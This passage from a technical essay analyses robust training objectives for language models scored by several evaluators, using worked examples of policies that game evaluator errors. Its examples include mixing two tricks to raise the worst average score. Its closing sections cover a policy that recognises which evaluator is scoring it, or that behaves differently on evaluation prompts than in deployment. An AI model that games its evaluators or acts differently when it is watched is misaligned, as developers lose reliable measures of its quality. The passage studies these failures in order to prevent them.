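Training is nearly adversarial, because the search for high scores leads to responses that the evaluator overrates. Using the worst-case rule as a training objective requires a counterpart in training for each part of the decision theory.

| Decision theory | Training |
|---|---|
| Act | Policy $\pi$ |
| Probability model | Evaluation distribution: prompts $D_i$ with evaluator $R_i$ |
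| Utility of a result | Score of a response |
| Expected utility under one model | Average score $J_i(\pi)$ |
| Set of models | The $k$ evaluation distributions |

The match is close if all the evaluation distributions share one evaluator and differ only in their prompts. The doubt is then about how often each kind of prompt will come up, much like the doubt about how many balls are blue. People betting on the urn know what \$90 is worth to them, so Van Oosten and Wang apply the same statistic under every model in the set. With several evaluators, two of them can give different scores to the same response to the same prompt, so the doubt is about the scale of value itself.

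We can force this into the old form by treating "evaluator $i$ is right" as a state of the world in which the policy $\pi$ has value $J_i(\pi)$. A probability model is then a set of weights on the evaluators, and the minimum expected value over all possible weights is the lowest $J_i(\pi)$. But this assumes, without justification, that values in different states are on the same scale. If a test suite and a language-model judge both give 0.6, then 0.6 must be as good when the test suite is right as when the judge is.

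The other mismatch is that the urn's contents don't depend on the bets, whereas an evaluator's average error depends on the policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) calls this decision-dependent misspecification. As training changes the responses, the reward model has to extrapolate to new ones. An evaluator can be accurate on the reference policy's responses and badly wrong on the trained policy's. Any assumption about the evaluators therefore has to hold for the policies that training might reach, not only the one it starts from.

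### A lower bound on true quality

Suppose true quality is a fixed weighted mixture of the evaluators' averages. That is, there are weights $w_i\geq 0$ that add up to 1 and satisfy, for every policy,

$$J^*(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^k w_i J_i(\pi).$$

Each $J_i(\pi)$ is at least as large as the smallest of them, so

$$J^*(\pi)\;\geq\;\sum_i w_i\,\min_j J_j(\pi)\;=\;\min_j J_j(\pi).$$

The developers don't need to know the weights to bound true quality. If code quality depends 70% on passing tests and 30% on readability, a policy that averages 0.6 on tests and 0.5 on readability has a true quality of 0.57. Someone who didn't know the split could still be sure that the true quality was at least 0.5.

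Real evaluators won't satisfy the condition exactly. Let $\varepsilon(\pi)$ be the amount by which the mixture overrates the policy, so that $J^*(\pi)\geq\sum_i w_iJ_i(\pi)-\varepsilon(\pi)$. The same argument then gives

$$J^*(\pi)\;\geq\;\min_j J_j(\pi)-\varepsilon(\pi).$$

This guarantee can be true but useless. In the programming example, both evaluators give trick C 0.9, but its true quality is 0.1. Every mixture of the two evaluators also gives it 0.9, so the error is always 0.8 and the guaranteed true quality is only 0.1.

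Wang and colleagues give a bound that helps to show how fast such an error can grow. For one prompt, let $h(y)$ be the size of the evaluator's error on response $y$. Then for every $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]\;\leq\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\Bigl(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\bigl[e^{\lambda h}\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Imagine an exploit that the reference policy produces once in a million responses. The evaluator's error is 1 on the exploit and 0 on everything else, so its average error at the start is one in a million. If training moves the policy by a divergence of 1, the best choice of $\lambda$ (about 11.5) gives a bound of roughly 0.095. The bound is tight here: a policy at that distance can produce the exploit in almost one response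 in ten. Always producing it takes a divergence of about 13.8. Near-perfect accuracy on the starting policy is thus compatible with large errors after modest training.

### The weights behind the robust optimum

Developers who train on a weighted sum of scores have to choose the weights in advance. The minimax theorem shows why the solution to the max-min objective also maximises a weighted sum, even though that objective seems not to require choosing weights.

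A weighted average is never below its smallest term, so taking the minimum over the evaluators is the same as taking it over all weightings $w$. Suppose also that policies can be mixed, by choosing at random which of two policies will answer. The average score of the mixture is then the same mixture of their average scores. The weighted score is therefore linear in the policy for fixed weights and linear in the weights for a fixed policy. Under these conditions (and with a finite number of possible responses), the minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places:

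$$\max_\pi\min_w\sum_i w_iJ_i(\pi)\;=\;\min_w\max_\pi\sum_i w_iJ_i(\pi)\;=\;v.$$

Let $\pi^*$ be a robust optimum, and let $w^*$ be weights that attain the minimum in the middle expression. Then

$$v=\min_i J_i(\pi^*)\;\leq\;\sum_i w^*_iJ_i(\pi^*)\;\leq\;\max_\pi\sum_i w_i^*J_i(\pi)=v.$$

Both ends equal $v$, so every term between them does too. The robust optimum is therefore a best response to the fixed weights $w^*$, meaning that no policy has a higher weighted score. The left equality also implies that $w^*$ gives positive weight only to evaluators tied for the lowest average.

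In this invented example, evaluator 1 rewards detail and evaluator 2 rewards brevity.

| Response | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Short | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A policy that gives long and short responses half the time each averages 0.55 with both evaluators, which beats the medium response's 0.5. Under the corresponding weights $w^*$, 5/12 and 7/12, the long and short responses are each worth 0.55 and the medium response 0.5, so the half-and-half policy is a best response. But "always long" is also a best response, and it averages only 0.3 with the evaluator that scores it lower. Even developers who knew $w^*$ therefore couldn't rely on maximizing the weighted sum to find the robust policy.

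The result also limits how much robustness can prevent gaming. The max-min objective finds the weights so that developers don't have to choose them, but its optimum still maximizes a weighted sum. If an exploit does best under $w^*$, the optimal policy will include it.

### An algorithm that alternates

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained image and text classifiers to do well on the worst of several groups of data. Their algorithm alternates between adjusting the groups' weights and improving the model. In terms of scores, each round first updates the weights,

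$$w_i\;\leftarrow\;\frac{w_i\,e^{-\eta J_i(\pi)}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\eta J_j(\pi)}},$$

and then changes the policy to raise $\sum_i w_iJ_i(\pi)$. The step size $\eta$ controls how quickly weight moves to the evaluators with low averages. An earlier method moved all the weight to the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

To see why alternation works in the ideal case, suppose that the policy step always finds an exact best response. The weighted score is then at least $v$ in every round, because no weighting can push the best response below $v$. The weight update has a known property called *no regret*. Over $T$ rounds, the total weighted score exceeds the lowest total from any single evaluator by at most some amount $B_T$, which grows more slowly than $T$. Putting the two facts together, for every evaluator $i$,

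$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T J_i(\pi_t)\;\geq\;v-\frac{B_T}{T}.$$

The left-hand side is the average score of a policy that picks one of the $T$ rounds at random and answers as that round's policy would. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) uses the same argument, which requires the objective to be linear in the policy.

The guarantee is for the average over rounds, and the last policy can be much worse. Take the long and short responses with equal initial weights and $\eta=1$. Under equal weights, the best policy always gives the long response. That policy gets 0.3 from evaluator 2, so the update cuts evaluator 1's weight from 0.50 to 0.35, and the best policy then always gives the short response. The next update restores equal weights, and the cycle repeats forever. Each round's policy has a lowest average score of 0.3 or 0.2 across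 the two evaluators, while choosing a round at random and using its policy gives 0.55.

Exact best responses would also take a lot of computation. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) discusses a guarantee that this kind of update gets within $\epsilon$ of the optimum in $2\ln N/\epsilon^2$ rounds when the adversary has $N$ options. For one problem with about a million options, the formula gives 3.4 billion rounds, although a different method reached the same accuracy in 2,000. For ten evaluators and an accuracy of 0.01, it gives about 46,000 rounds, each of which would be a complete training run. Sagawa and colleagues instead took a single gradient step per round, which added less than 5% to ordinary training time.

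### Where neural networks depart from the theorem

A language model's responses are random, so a flexible enough model could represent the half-and-half policy by itself. But training adjusts the model's parameters, and average scores aren't linear in them. Averaging the parameters of a model that writes long responses and one that writes short responses doesn't generally produce a model that writes each kind half the time. Wang and colleagues add that the same parameters shape the responses to many prompts, so training can't optimize the distribution of responses for each prompt separately.

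Sagawa and colleagues prove that, if the losses are convex in the parameters and the sets involved are convex and compact, the worst-case optimum minimises the loss for some fixed weighting of the data. They show that this can fail without convexity, using a counterexample with one parameter and two data points. The robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to one of two other solutions, both with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

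Without convexity, the guarantees are weaker. Cao and Li (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, prove that their algorithm for worst-group training of a single artificial neuron comes within a constant factor of the best solution. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies alternating updates to language models, and the assumptions behind its convergence result hold if training changes only the final layer. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the convergence argument for max-min methods for human preferences needs a convex target set and exact best responses, neither of which developers have when they train a whole network on a learned reward.

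None of this invalidates the lower bound on true quality. If the mixture condition holds, the lowest average bounds the quality of any policy, however the developers found it. A poor optimiser just produces a policy whose bound is lower than it could have been.

The bound has to hold on new prompts, though, and Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-case training can fail on new data. One of their tasks was to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. With ordinary settings, average-loss training and worst-group training both fitted the training set almost perfectly, and both got 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in the test set. When a strong penalty on large parameters stopped the networks from memorising the data, worst-group test accuracy was 37.8% with average-loss training and 86.7% with worst-group training.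 The alternating algorithm can therefore work well without its convexity assumptions, but the lowest average has to be measured on prompts that the policy hasn't trained on.

### Value, gain and regret

The objective so far, the worst-case value $\min_i J_i(\pi)$, is a lower bound on how good the policy is, but a policy can raise this value and still become worse. Suppose training moves evaluator 1's average from 0.8 to 0.6 and evaluator 2's from 0.4 to 0.5. The minimum rises from 0.4 to 0.5, but if evaluator 1 is right, true quality has fallen by 0.2. If evaluator 1 instead has weight $w$ in true quality and evaluator 2 has the rest, the change is $0.1-0.3w$, which is a loss whenever $w$ exceeds 1/3. The lower bound still holds, since true quality is at least 0.5 after training. But ending up below the starting point is reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition, so improving the worst-case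 value doesn't rule out reward hacking.

Maximising the worst-case *gain* over the reference policy does, if the mixture condition holds. Because the same weights apply to both policies,

$$J^*(\pi)-J^*(\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_i w_i\bigl[J_i(\pi)-J_i(\pi_{\text{ref}})\bigr]\;\geq\;\min_i\bigl[J_i(\pi)-J_i(\pi_{\text{ref}})\bigr].$$

The reference policy has a gain of zero with every evaluator. If it is among the available policies, the largest worst-case gain can't be negative, so the policy that attains it is at least as good as the reference policy. In the example, the smallest gain is −0.2, so the reference policy scores higher on the objective. If the mixture differs from true quality by at most $\varepsilon$ for each policy, the possible loss is at most $2\varepsilon$. The result is also useful when the optimiser doesn't find the maximum, because any policy that raises every evaluator's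 average has a positive worst-case gain.

The requirement that the mixture weights be fixed matters much more for gains than it did for value. For a single policy, the mixture condition requires little more than that true quality be at least the lowest evaluator average, since any number between the lowest and highest averages is a mixture of them with some weights. For a gain, the weights have to stay the same as the policy changes. Suppose training raises the two evaluators' averages from 0.80 and 0.40 to 0.85 and 0.42. If evaluator 1 was accurate for the reference policy but the trained policy exploits its errors, and evaluator 2 is accurate for the trained policy, true quality has dropped from 0.80 to 0.42. The worst-case gain is still positive, at 0.02, so it doesn't detect this ordinary case of gaming.

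Worst-case *regret* compares the policy with the best that each evaluator would allow:

$$\rho(\pi)=\max_i\Bigl[\max_{\pi'}J_i(\pi')-J_i(\pi)\Bigr].$$

Under the mixture condition,

$$J^*(\pi)\;\geq\;\sum_i w_i\max_{\pi'}J_i(\pi')-\rho(\pi)\;\geq\;\max_{\pi'}J^*(\pi')-\rho(\pi).$$

The second inequality holds because choosing a separate policy for each evaluator does at least as well as choosing one policy for all of them. Regret therefore bounds how far the policy falls short of the best achievable quality.

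The three criteria can disagree. Suppose training must end at one of these four policies.

| Policy | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Lowest average | Smallest gain | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| K | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.50** | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| L | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.42 | **0.02** | 0.15 |
| M | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.03 | **0.13** |

Value selects K, gain selects L and regret selects M. M is within 0.13 of the best achievable quality under any fixed weights, but it is slightly worse than the reference policy if evaluator 2 is right. Gain is the better criterion for developers who mainly want to avoid making a working model worse.

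Regret has another drawback when evaluators can be gamed. To calculate it, developers need the highest score each evaluator would give any policy, and an exploit may earn that score. In the programming example, evaluator 1's maximum of 1.0 comes from trick A, so the honest solution has a regret of 0.3 for not using the trick.

Still, optimising worst-case value can be so cautious that it discards useful information, and Wang and colleagues show how using regret avoids this. They start from one learned reward and allow the true rewards for a prompt to differ from it by a total of at most $\delta$ across all responses. Suppose two responses have learned rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, and $\delta=0.5$. An adversary who wants to minimise value subtracts the whole 0.5 from the reward of whichever response the policy gives more often. The best policy therefore gives each response half the time, ignoring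 that one scored higher. An adversary who wants to maximise regret instead adds the 0.5 to the reward of a response that the policy gives too rarely. The best policy then gives the higher-scoring response 70% of the time, which hedges but preserves the ranking.

Wang and colleagues measured the highest quality reached during training with a separate "gold" reward model that the policy never trained on. Their regret method reached 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, another standard training algorithm. Training on worst-case value reached only 0.79, which was worse than using no robust objective. The comparison used a set of rewards around a single proxy, so it doesn't establish how the criteria would rank with a short list of separate evaluators.

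### Regret when the reward is right but the situations are rare

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) tests regret where the evaluator is reliable but it is uncertain which situations the policy will meet. *Goal misgeneralization* means that a policy remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In one environment, a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top-left corner of almost every training maze, so a policy that always goes to the corner does nearly as well as one that looks for the cheese. The two policies behave differently only when the cheese is elsewhere.

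Training on average reward gives little protection against learning the corner policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes have the cheese outside the corner, the corner policy's average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. Training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average can therefore end at the corner policy whenever $\alpha\leq\varepsilon$. A regret-maximising adversary would choose the mazes where the corner policy fails. Because the policy can see the whole maze, a single policy can be optimal in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero has an expected regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every maze, and therefore on any mix of mazes it might meet after training.

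The experiments used three environments on 13-by-13 grids, with $\alpha$ ranging from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Ordinary training drew mazes from a fixed mix. The regret-based methods stored mazes with high estimated regret and trained on those, and one of them, ACCEL, also created new mazes by making small edits to stored ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated regret in two ways. The first subtracted the policy's current reward from the highest reward any training attempt had achieved in that maze. The second subtracted it from the true maximum, which they calculated with a graph algorithm.

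The cheese was usually in the corner, and ordinary training misgeneralised unless at least about 10% of the mazes had it elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact maximum was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one in 100,000. With the estimated maximum, however, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex environment, where the mouse has to collect keys and open chests. High rewards were rare in the mazes that mattered, so the method underestimated what a good policy could achieve there.

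Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried worst-case value, which failed even on ordinary mazes. The adversary looked for mazes with the lowest reward and found ones where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. For most training mixes, around 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the mazes the generator produced with the cheese in the corner. No policy can get any reward in an unsolvable maze, so the mouse had nothing to learn from. Unsolvable mazes have zero regret, so the regret-based methods soon dropped them. An evaluator that gives everything low scores would similarly dominate the worst-case value.

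The strongest part of the theory doesn't transfer to a choice among evaluators, because a language model can't tell from a prompt which evaluator is right, as a mouse can see where the cheese is. Often no policy is best for all the evaluators, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is above zero, as it is in the table of four policies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens in the corresponding case, where the policy can't see which maze it is in. Once regret on the hardest mix reaches its minimum, the objective gives no incentive to reduce regret below that level on easier mixes. The experiments also assumed a correct reward on the rare mazes, so they are evidence about unfamiliar situations and not about gamed evaluators.

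### The problem of units

The max-min objective compares the evaluators' average scores directly, so the result depends on the scales they use. In the earlier example with a long and a short response, the robust policy gives each half the time. Doubling all of evaluator 2's scores doesn't change how it ranks responses, but the robust policy then gives the long response about 82% of the time. Adding 0.6 to each of its scores instead makes the robust policy always give the long response, because evaluator 2's average is then never below evaluator 1's. Doubling evaluator 2's scores can also change which policy maximizes a weighted sum, but adding a constant cannot.

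Constants of this kind are arbitrary in one of the most common types of evaluator. Developers often fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$\Pr(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[R(x,y)-R(x,y')]}}.$$

The predicted choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the rewards of all responses to prompt $x$ therefore leaves every predicted choice unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. The comparisons can't determine these constants, so two reward models that fit the data equally well can have very different average rewards. Which model has the lower average may be an accident of how the developers fitted them.

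The formula fixes a unit, since a reward difference of 1 means that 73% of choices favour the better response. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out that a difference near zero means choices are close to fifty-fifty. The scale therefore measures how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters. For example, the difference is 4.6 if 99% of people prefer a response without a spelling mistake, but only 0.4 if 60% choose the safer of two medical answers.

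Gain removes part of the problem, because $c(x)$ appears in both averages and cancels if the trained and reference policies answer the same prompts. It also cancels in regret, but not in value. Changing an evaluator's unit still affects which policy has the largest worst-case gain, but not whether a gain is positive, because multiplying scores by a positive number never turns a rise into a fall. So if true quality is any sum of the $J_i$ with non-negative weights, plus a constant, a policy that lowers none of the averages can't be worse than the reference policy, whatever units the evaluators use.

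Developers need a common scale to compare the sizes of gains across evaluators. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compares two methods of creating one. The first rescales each reward by its minimum and maximum, which developers have to know beforehand. The second scores each response against the rest of its batch, and at its sharpest setting it keeps only the response's rank. The two methods gave similar trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness. But the average rank within a batch is the same however good the batch is, so developers can't use ranks to tell which evaluator rates the policy lowest or whether the policy's average rating has fallen. GRPO's rescaling has the same limitation, because it sets every group's mean to zero. An algorithm that alternates between updating the evaluator weights and the policy therefore has to update the weights from scores that still reflect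 how highly each evaluator rates the batch overall.

A third option is to standardize rewards on the reference policy's behaviour. Liu and colleagues require every reward function in their ambiguity set to have the same mean and standard deviation on that behaviour. The common mean makes value and gain differ only by a constant, so both criteria select the same policy, and the standard deviation serves as the unit. With separate evaluators, this unit can be a problem. An evaluator that checks for something the reference policy almost never does will give that policy nearly constant scores, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies every later change. If the standard deviation is 0.01, a drop of 0.02 counts as two units. That may be what developers want from a check for dangerous behaviour, but it would also let a trivial formatting check dominate the worst case.

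## The worst average score and the average worst score

Developers who have put their evaluators on a common scale still have to decide whether to take the minimum before or after averaging. The max-min objective used so far takes it after: it averages each evaluator's scores over the policy's responses and takes the lowest average, called the *worst average score*. The other option is to take the lowest score each response gets from any evaluator and then average those scores, which gives the *average worst score*.

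The programming example shows how much the choice matters. We leave out trick C here, which fools both evaluators, because a later section covers such errors. The honest solution scores 0.7 with both evaluators, trick A scores 1.0 and 0.5, and trick B scores 0.5 and 1.0.

| Policy | Worst average score | Average worst score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the honest solution | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.70 |
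| Always trick A, or always trick B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tricks A and B, half the time each | **0.75** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The even mix of the two tricks averages 0.75 with each evaluator. No policy has a higher worst average score, because the lower of two averages can't exceed their mean, and no response has a mean score above 0.75 across the two evaluators. A perfect optimiser of the worst average score would therefore replace the honest solution with the two tricks, and true quality would end at 0.5. The average worst score counts each trick as 0.5 however often the policy uses it, so maximising it leads to the honest solution.

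The mix doesn't have to be exactly even, since any share of trick A between 40% and 60% beats the honest solution's 0.70. The policy doesn't have to be random either. It could use trick A on half of the prompts and trick B on the other half, with the same two averages. Developers could catch that version by averaging each evaluator's scores over several responses to the same prompt, then taking the minimum for that prompt. But a policy that picks a trick at random on every prompt would still get 0.75.

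### Why the average worst score is never higher

Suppose all the evaluators score responses to the same prompts. For any response $y$ to any prompt $x$, the lowest score is at most the score from evaluator $j$, whichever evaluator that is:

$$\min_i R_i(x,y)\;\leq\;R_j(x,y).$$

Averaging both sides over the policy's responses preserves the inequality, so the average worst score is at most $J_j(\pi)$. This is true for every $j$, including the one with the lowest average. Hence

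$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Bigl[\min_i R_i(x,y)\Bigr]\;\leq\;\min_j J_j(\pi).$$

The gap is the average difference between the score a response gets from the evaluator with the lowest average and the lowest score it gets from any evaluator. For the even mix, evaluator 1 gives trick A 0.5 more than evaluator 2 does, and trick A makes up half of the responses, so the gap is 0.25. The worst average score and the average worst score are equal only if one evaluator gives the lowest score to every response the policy produces.

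The average worst score is also easier to optimise. It is the average of a single combined score, $R_{\min}(x,y)=\min_i R_i(x,y)$, so it is one of the response-by-response rules that Li and colleagues analyse. Developers can give that score to GRPO without alternating between policy and weights. In a group with one honest solution and one of each trick, the honest solution gets an advantage of +1.41 and each trick gets −0.71, so the first update already favours the honest solution. A policy also gains nothing by mixing responses, because the average of a single score is never higher than the score of the best response.

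### When a mix is a real hedge

The worst average score favours the mix because of uncertainty aversion, the axiom that a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. Tricks A and B each score 0.5 under the max-min rule, and their mixture scores higher because they do badly with different evaluators.

The bets on blue and yellow balls worked in the same way, and hedging between them helped because a coin toss gave a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contained. Hedging between the tricks would also help if one evaluator were right about every response. If evaluator 1 were always right, trick A would be worth 1.0 and trick B 0.5, so the mix would average 0.75. The mix would also average 0.75 if evaluator 2 were always right. But each evaluator is right about one trick and wrong about the other, and the worst average score doesn't account for that possibility.

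Economists have studied a similar difference in the timing of a coin toss. In *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, Akita and Nakamura (2025) imagine someone who knows neither city's weather and is offered a \$100 bet that it is at least 20°C in Athens and another that it is at least 20°C in Beijing. If a coin toss picks the bet before the weather is settled, the person is left with a bet whose odds are as unknown as before. If the toss comes afterward and only one city is warm, the person has an even chance of \$100, whichever city it is. One of Akita and Nakamura's axioms makes the late toss at least as good as the early one. For someone with a fixed set of probability models, the late toss is worth the minimum of an average and the early toss is worth the average of two minima, so the axiom has the same form as the inequality above.

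Whether a coin toss helps is an old dispute. *Randomize at your own Risk* recounts that Raiffa questioned aversion to ambiguity in 1961, arguing that a randomising device with known odds can turn uncertainty into risk. In Ke and Zhang's *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (2020), the answer depends on when nature moves. In their model, nature picks a set of probability models before the person acts and picks one model from that set afterwards. Randomising can then remove only part of the ambiguity, because it does not protect against a choice nature makes after seeing how the coin fell.

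The average worst score assumes an adversary who reads each response and then picks the evaluator, while the worst average score assumes one who knows the policy but has to pick a single evaluator for all its responses. Training on gamed evaluators is like the first case, because which evaluator is wrong depends on the response.

It is sometimes right to assume the weaker adversary. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) describes problems in which one objective from a known set is correct throughout, and notes that randomising suits someone who will act many times and cares about the total. The earlier example with long, medium and short responses could be one of these problems if readers consistently want either detail or brevity and the developers don't know which. The average worst score selects the medium response, which scores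 0.5. The half-and-half policy scores 0.55 whichever preference readers have, so the more cautious choice lowers the score by 0.05 without any benefit in return.

### What each lower bound requires

The worst average score is never higher than true quality if some fixed mixture of the evaluators is right for every policy. No fixed mixture is right for both tricks, because it would need all its weight on evaluator 2 to avoid overrating trick A and all its weight on evaluator 1 to avoid overrating trick B. A policy that uses each trick half the time scores 0.75 under every weighting, which is 0.25 too high.

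The average worst score needs a different condition. Write $R^*(x,y)$ for the true quality of a response, and suppose that for each prompt and response at least one evaluator doesn't overrate it:

$$\min_i R_i(x,y)\;\leq\;R^*(x,y).$$

If at least one evaluator scores each response accurately, the lowest score for a response is at most its true quality, so the policy's average worst score is at most its average true quality. The accurate evaluator can differ between responses, and the bound holds even if nobody knows which one it is. In the example, evaluator 2 is right about trick A, evaluator 1 is right about trick B and both are right about the honest solution, so the average worst score equals true quality for every mix of the three. If some responses are overrated by every evaluator, the bound weakens by the average amount by which the lowest score exceeds true quality.

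The average worst score is never higher than the worst average score, so it is a valid lower bound whenever the worst average score is. It can also be valid when the worst average score is not, as the tricks show. Developers who choose the average worst score therefore get a guarantee that holds in more cases, but the guaranteed level is often lower.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) states the response-by-response condition for a set of reward models, and concludes that optimising the minimum won't then lead to *overoptimization*, where the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. That conclusion is slightly too strong. Suppose the reference policy's usual response has a true quality of 0.7, but one harsh evaluator gives it 0.3. Another response has a true quality of 0.5, and every evaluator scores it correctly. Neither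 response is overrated, yet training on the minimum replaces the better one with the worse one.

We can still limit the loss. If training has raised the average worst score above the reference policy's, then

$$J^*(\pi)\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_{\min}]\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R_{\min}]\;=\;J^*(\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\bigl[R^*-R_{\min}\bigr].$$

True quality can therefore fall by at most the amount by which the minimum underrates the reference policy's responses. In this example, that limit is 0.4 and the actual loss is 0.2. Developers can estimate the limit before training by having experts grade a sample of those responses. They can't test for overrating in the same way, because the policy may not have produced the responses that matter yet.

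Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed record of past behaviour, presents the same choice. Many methods subtract a safety margin from the estimated value of every action in every state. The method in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) instead starts with a set of candidate value functions, each of which predicts the future reward from every state and action. It keeps those that fit the data and takes a single minimum over them, at the starting state. In a standard linear setting with $d$ dimensions and few actions, this lowers the proven upper bound on how much data training needs by a factor of about $d$. This is good evidence that minimising point by point can be wasteful. But the guarantee depends on the candidate set containing the true value function, or a close approximation to it. The corresponding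 assumption for evaluators is that a single evaluator is right about every response, which is implausible once the policy has learned to exploit their separate flaws.

### The price of a minimum on every response

Computing the average worst score requires every evaluator to score every response, which means ten million scores for ten evaluators and a million responses. Developers who use the worst average score can draw one evaluator for each response, with probabilities equal to the current weights, and the expected training signal is still that of the weighted sum. They also need each evaluator's average score, which they can estimate from a sample. If an expert panel's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of a thousand scores has a standard error of about 0.006. To be included in a response-by-response minimum, the panel would have to score every response.

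Noise is a problem too, because errors that cancel in an average lower the expected minimum. Suppose two evaluators are right on average, but their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The lower of the two scores is then too low by $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$, on average. With five evaluators, the lowest score is too low by about $1.16\sigma$ on average. If $\sigma$ were the same for all responses, their expected minimums would all fall equally and the ranking by expected minimum wouldn't change. But evaluators are likely to be less consistent on unusual work. With two evaluators and $\sigma=0.2$, an original solution worth 0.7 has an expected minimum of about 0.59, which is lower than that of a routine solution both reliably score at 0.6.

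Differences in scale also matter when the minimum is taken separately for each response. A reward model can add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for one prompt. This may make its scores the lowest on every response to that prompt, so that the other models have no influence there. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over an ensemble for each response, but first corrects each model's rewards with a term computed from other responses to the same prompt. The correction uses the convention that the true reward averages zero on each prompt.

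*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the minimum depends only on the lowest score. If eight of ten reward models rate a response highly and two flag it, the minimum may be the same as if all ten had flagged it. The paper cites earlier experiments in which the minimum did worse than the plain mean when the ensemble was small or its members made similar errors.

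Coste and colleagues' results are more favourable. They trained five small reward models on the same data, starting from different random seeds, and measured true quality with a much larger "gold" reward model. In one set of tests, the policy wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, and the reward models picked the best. Compared with using a single reward model, both the minimum and the mean improved final quality by up to about 30%, or 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, quality eventually declined under the mean but not under the minimum. In tests with the PPO training algorithm, the minimum reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it until the researchers added a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered quality considerably. They didn't test the worst average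 score, so their results support taking the minimum on each response but don't show that this is better than taking it after averaging.

### When the policy can tell who is scoring

So far both evaluators have scored responses to the same prompts. The general max-min formula also allows each evaluation distribution to have its own prompts, and the policy may then be able to predict from a prompt which evaluator will score the response. For example, requests for a function with named inputs and outputs might usually go to a test suite, while requests to tidy up existing code might usually go to a language-model judge.

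If the two kinds of prompt never overlap, the policy's responses to one kind have no effect on its average for the other. It can do its best on each separately, so

$$\max_\pi\min_i J_i(\pi)\;=\;\min_i\max_\pi J_i(\pi).$$

Ordinarily the left side is smaller, because one way of responding has to serve all the evaluators. Any protection the minimum gave came from that compromise. In the programming example, the policy can avoid the compromise by using trick A when it expects evaluator 1 and trick B when it expects evaluator 2. It then averages 1.0 with both evaluators, which is the highest possible worst average score, while true quality is 0.5.

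Even unreliable recognition can do damage. If the policy identifies the evaluator correctly with probability $q$, its average score with each one is $0.5+0.5q$, which is 0.95 when $q=0.9$. Suppose the honest solution scored 0.8 with both evaluators instead of 0.7. Honesty would then be best for a policy that could only guess at random, since the mix of tricks averages 0.75, but a policy that identified the evaluator correctly more than 60% of the time would score higher by cheating.

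The simulated mouse benefited from seeing which kind of maze it was in, because the reward was correct in every maze. Evaluators can be wrong, so it is harmful if a policy can tell which evaluator is scoring it, because it can then exploit that evaluator's errors.

A policy that recognizes evaluation prompts can also behave differently in deployment. Imagine two policies that respond identically to every evaluation prompt but differently to real users. They have the same averages $J_i$, although one may serve users well and the other badly. No mixture of the averages can match true quality in deployment for both policies, so the lower bound no longer applies. A policy trained on this objective may still serve users well, but its score would be the same if it didn't. The average worst score has the same limitation, because it is also an average over training prompts.

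### Networks that fit every group

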